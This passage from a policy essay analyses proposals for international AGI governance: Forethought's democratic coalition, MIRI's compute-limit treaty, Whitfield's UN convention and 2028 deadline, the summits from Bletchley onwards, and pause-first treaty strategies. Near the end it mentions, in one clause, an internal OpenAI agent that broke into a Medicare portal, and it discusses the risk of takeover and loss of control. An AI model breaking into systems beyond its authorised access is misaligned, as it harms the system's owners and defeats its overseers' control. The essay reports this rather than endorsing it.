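That fear leads the research organisation Forethought to differ from Whitfield and propose that a coalition of democracies build AGI together. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) names the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand as founders, along with countries essential to chip production, such as the Netherlands and Japan. The United States would have 52% of the votes, but major decisions would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. China could join later. Countries outside the project that stopped training frontier models would receive benefits, and those that refused would lose AI-related trade.

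Forethought tentatively prefers this to a UN-led project because it seems more feasible, makes fewer concessions to authoritarian countries and avoids deadlock in the Security Council. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) adds another argument, based on what would happen if the first AGI project became a de facto world government. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number of people with a say by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it only by ten or so. This makes the first step more important only if the gain is measured as a multiple. Measured in people, the second step matters far more, because it would give a say to more than seven billion who would otherwise have none.

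Forethought concedes that its plan has less legitimacy than a UN project and is less likely to include China, which could lead to racing or conflict. It also thinks excluded countries might steal the AI, take shortcuts on safety or even attack. These are good reasons for Whitfield's inclusive approach. The coalition would also train larger models than companies otherwise would, to gain a lead that would let it slow down later. If the lead proved too small, the coalition would have sped up the race without being able to slow down afterward.

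The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, wants to stop the race instead. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those that use more than 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, released in early 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Because the two governments don't trust each other, inspectors would locate the specialised chips used for training and check how they were being used.

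The Axios report *First look* describes a milder version from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, in which the two powers would agree on a "verified slowdown" and delay superintelligence until 2040.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI agree with Whitfield that the rules must eventually cover every country. They estimate that if only the US paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that under a deal between only the US and China, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They disagree with him about who should decide. Their executive council would start with two members so that it could change the rules quickly, but Whitfield thought even the G7 was too narrow to be legitimate. They admit that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. A UN convention would need the consent of the American and Chinese governments to be effective,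 as well as that of many others.

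## How the timetable shortened after ChatGPT and the Bletchley summit

Winning the consent of so many governments takes years, and in June 2023 Whitfield wrote in an Inter Press Service article that AGI might emerge in five years. He said a UN regime should be fully functioning by then, which means by about June 2028. In 2021 he had only asked for global rules "the sooner the better".

### A deadline taken from Hinton and Bengio

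The five years come from the forecasts of two pioneers of deep learning, Hinton and Bengio. Whitfield reported that both had radically brought forward their estimates for AGI. Hinton, who had previously thought it was some 50 or 60 years away, now expected it in 5 to 20 years, and Bengio in 5 to 50. Counted from mid-2023, that means 2028 to 2043 for Hinton and 2028 to 2073 for Bengio.

Whitfield took the earliest date in both ranges. AGI by 2028 is not likely under either forecast, and he calls it only a possibility. Planning for the earliest date still makes sense if being late is much worse than being early. For example, if premature rules did 1 unit of harm and late rules did 100, hurrying would be worthwhile once the chance of AGI by 2028 was above about one per cent. Those numbers are invented, and hurrying could do considerable harm. Early rules might hold back useful science, and diplomats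 who write them before AGI exists may regulate the wrong things.

Whitfield's evidence of rapid progress was the improvement from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to its GPT-4. On the American bar exam, which qualifies people to practise law, GPT-3.5 had scored around the 10th percentile and GPT-4 around the 90th. Eric Martínez challenged the higher figure in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024). The 90th percentile matched the results of a February sitting, when many candidates are retaking an exam they failed in July. Martínez estimated that, among first-time candidates, GPT-4 would rank at about the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays.

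A percentile is also a poor basis for projecting progress over "the next 3, 6 or 12 months", as Whitfield does. It is a rank among human candidates, so it can't go above 100, and a modest improvement in the middle of the field overtakes many people. But the deadline rests on the two forecasts, not on the bar exam, and Hinton and Bengio had far more evidence than one test. Later models are also much more capable than GPT-4. Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, said in July 2026 that there were no signs of the pace slowing, according to the UN.

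Whitfield doubted that there was time for the three steps that Margrethe Vestager, then a European commissioner, had suggested: national rules, then agreements between like-minded states, then the UN. He wanted governments to change the order and proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI, a treaty that would set goals and institutions first and leave detailed duties to later agreements. A forum of governments, companies and civil society, modelled on the Internet Governance Forum, would help a UN advisory body draw up the roadmap.

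Whitfield wanted this roadmap to have "a firm timeline", but he offered hardly any dates. His only checkpoint before 2028 was the AI safety summit that Britain was planning for that autumn.

### What Whitfield asked of Bletchley

A month later, in *AI Safety and the UN Security Council*, Whitfield wanted governments at the summit to agree that AI needs global governance, commit to an ambitious roadmap, and raise safety's share of AI research spending to 10% at first and then rapidly to 50%. He said nobody should develop a language model with more computing power than GPT-4 until people properly understood how such models work. He also wanted the summit to acknowledge that humanity should cede leadership to a superior intelligence only if society chooses to, and never by mistake.

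The limit on computing power was already a conditional halt, with a condition that was hard to meet. Researchers still can't fully explain how large language models produce their answers, so the halt could have lasted for many years. The last request is surprisingly permissive given Whitfield's warnings about extinction, since it would let people hand over control deliberately. He doesn't say how a society would make that choice, or whether one country could make it for the rest.

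The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration promising to cooperate on AI safety. Bengio was to lead an international scientific report, and government safety institutes would be able to test new language models before their release. The One World Trust called the summit a "great success".

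That was generous by the standard of Whitfield's list. Governments had agreed to cooperate, but they had set no target for safety spending, no limit on the size of models, and no roadmap beyond a plan to meet again. The Trust did note that testing was voluntary, as the companies were already pointing out, and that it was unclear what would happen if a test showed that a model needed major changes. Speakers at the One World Trust's webinar *Bletchley Unpacked* (2023), held eight days later, added that the summit would not have been a success if it turned out to be a one-off.

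At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. This partly answered the Trust's question about failed tests, but the promise was again voluntary. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States declined to sign the final declaration, as did Britain, which had started the series. New Delhi hosted the next summit in February 2026, and the one after that is due in Switzerland.

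The process did not lead to binding rules. At a session in New Delhi, the former American diplomat Eileen Donahoe said that existing ways of managing AI risk were poorly suited to its scale, fragmented or not binding enough, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, called for a slowdown until scientists broadly agreed that development was safe. Digital Watch reported that the panellists thought the next 12 to 24 months were critical, a period ending by February 2028, close to Whitfield's deadline. But organisations that promote AI safety hosted the session, so agreement about the urgency was to be expected.

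### A pause first and a stronger treaty later

In the first half of 2024, Whitfield's working group was still seeking an agreement through the UN. In a submission for WFM-IGP, it called for a world conference on AI governance in 2025, after which states would appoint negotiators for a framework convention. The submission does not mention a pause, though it is short and deals with the wording of a UN agreement. That September, the UN's Summit of the Future approved a Global Digital Compact, which provided for a scientific panel and a dialogue but no treaty negotiations. The One World Trust called the process "far too slow".

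By November Whitfield's first priority was a pause. On the 9th he took part in a webinar about *A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI. The webinar was held by London Futurists, a discussion group that Wood chairs. Wood lists the plan's three phases as safety, stability and flourishing. ControlAI wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence in Phase 0 and to build lasting international institutions in Phase 1.

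Whitfield answered two of the audience's questions in writing, and Wood published the answers on 12 November. One questioner feared that by the end of Phase 0, one or two states or individuals might have entrenched their power for decades. Whitfield replied that work on Phase 1 could begin early, but that "the initial priority is to pause the further development towards AGI". He said that once governments had done that, they could stand up to the big technology companies, and he thought this would be difficult but not dystopian.

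A pause on the way to AGI is stricter than a ban on superintelligence, because in Whitfield's terms AGI comes first. But without a test for AGI, it's hard to say which models the pause would have stopped.

The other question was about ControlAI's plan to give major states permanent seats on an executive board, each with a veto over its decisions. The questioner thought the vetoes would make wide compliance impossible, and pointed out that the veto had blocked the Baruch Plan of 1946 and its Soviet counterpart, the Gromyko Plan. Whitfield replied that governments could agree much more quickly on a treaty that kept vetoes than on one that removed them. He suggested starting with a treaty just sufficient for Phase 0 and following it with "a more robust Baruch style agreement" for the long term.

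The history of 1946 partly supports both the questioner and Whitfield. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear activities, with no country able to veto the punishment of violations. The Soviet Union wanted existing bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The veto helped defeat the plan, as the questioner said, but so did the attempt to abolish it, since a government can refuse to sign a treaty whatever its voting rules. This fits Whitfield's claim that a treaty without vetoes would take longer.

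Whitfield's treaty would be quick to negotiate, but its enforcement would be weaker. If penalties needed the board's approval, a permanent member caught secretly training a forbidden model could block them. It could also block stricter limits when better training methods made the old ones useless. Negotiators could avoid some of these vetoes by writing limits, inspections and automatic penalties into the treaty itself, but they could no longer agree it quickly because they would have to settle all the difficult points at the start.

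The nuclear test bans show how the two stages might go. In July 1963, after years of failed talks on a complete ban, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain needed less than two weeks to agree to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty was in force by October. The UN General Assembly adopted a complete ban only in 1996, and it is still not in force.

The 1963 treaty was also easier to police than AI training, because each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance, whereas inspectors of AI training would first have to find the chips. Scher and colleagues would phase in their proposed agreement.

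I think the second stage is the weaker part of Whitfield's proposal. States that kept their vetoes in the first treaty would have little reason to give them up in the next. The UN's founders provided in 1945 for a conference to review its Charter, including the veto, but governments have never held one. Still, if the choice is between a weak pause and no pause, it makes sense to start with the weak one, as Whitfield proposes, because a stronger treaty would be useless if it came after a loss of control.

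Whitfield also volunteered for the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, which Rufo Guerreschi launched on 18 December 2024. Guerreschi's funding appeal, *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, credits Whitfield with 60 hours of work and $600. The appeal proposes a global organisation with an agency to enforce safety standards, a second agency for IT security, and a public AI laboratory costing several hundred billion dollars.

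In *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, Guerreschi (2025) argues that ordinary treaty-making would certainly fail. He wants states to hold an assembly like the convention that drafted the American constitution in 1787, but with more say for powerful countries. The states at that convention already shared a congress and had recently won a war together, so it is an optimistic model for the United States and China. Whitfield's 60 hours show that he supported the campaign, but he may not have agreed with every part of it.

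### Could rules be ready by 2028?

Past negotiations give some idea of what meeting a five-year deadline would require. The table includes the UN climate convention because Whitfield's group named it as a precedent in 2024.

| Process | Starting point | Milestone | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI treaty | Feasibility study, December 2020 | Adoption, May 2024 | 3 years 5 months |
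| UN advisory body on AI | Proposal, June 2020 | Formation, October 2023 | 3 years 4 months |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | First meeting, March 2026 | 1 year 5 months |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | First session, July 2026 | 1 year 9 months |
| UN climate convention | Negotiating mandate, December 1990 | Entry into force, March 1994 | 3 years 3 months |

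If governments had begun negotiating in June 2023 and kept to the pace of the climate convention, an AI convention could have been in force by September 2026. Whitfield's deadline was therefore demanding but not absurd when he set it. If they began in December 2026, a convention negotiated at the same pace would enter into force in March 2030, nearly two years too late. The group's other precedent, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, took nine years to negotiate and twelve more to enter into force.

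Even a convention in force by 2028 might not be the "fully functioning" regime Whitfield wanted. The climate convention set no binding limits on emissions, and the protocol that set them took effect only in 2005. The Council of Europe's treaty arrived about when he had predicted, and the Trust calls it the first binding international treaty on AI. But the treaty lets governments choose how to apply it to private companies and exempts national security.

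The new UN panel's 40 experts assess evidence, and *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) describes the Dialogue as a space for governments and others to deliberate. Neither body is negotiating a treaty. The Dialogue's second session is due in May 2027, thirteen months before Whitfield's deadline. The UN's leaders sound as worried as Whitfield. Secretary-General António Guterres told the panel's first meeting that it was "in a race against time", according to Global Issues' *'The world is looking to you for clarity'*. In June 2026 the panel warned that AI was outpacing governments' ability to adapt, the UN reported.

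A short treaty between the main powers could come faster if their leaders wanted one. Guerreschi has appealed to Donald Trump to finish what Harry Truman started in 1946. In September 2026, however, Trump dismissed fears that AI could wipe out humanity as a hoax, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Calls AI Extinction Fears a 'HOAX'* (2026). In the summer of 2026, ControlAI's founder was still asking for the treaty that Phase 0 requires (Miotti, *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, 2026).

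Leaders can change their minds quickly after a scare, as they did when they agreed to the 1963 test ban nine months after the Cuban missile crisis. But Whitfield's central argument is that governments shouldn't wait for a similar scare over AI.

On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated British AI bill, which reverses Vestager's order and is closer to Whitfield's. Unlike the G7, the G20 includes China and Russia, but it can't make binding law. Even if the compact succeeded, governments would still have to turn its principles into rules in the months before June 2028.

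The 2028 date is still disputed. Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said in November 2026 that he saw a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", which means before the end of 2029. His warning lends Whitfield some support, but it is not wholly independent, because Christiano was speaking at the Hinton Lectures and Whitfield took his own deadline partly from Hinton.

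In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy and society much more slowly, over decades, because people and organisations adopt new methods slowly even when the technology improves fast. Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden mass unemployment. It is less reassuring about loss of control, which could begin inside a developer's own systems before anyone else adopts the model; the OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal was an internal one.

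Whitfield's last known dated statement on AI is the set of answers from November 2024. In them, he called Phase 0 "extremely urgent" but gave no new date, and it is unknown whether he still stands by the 2028 date.
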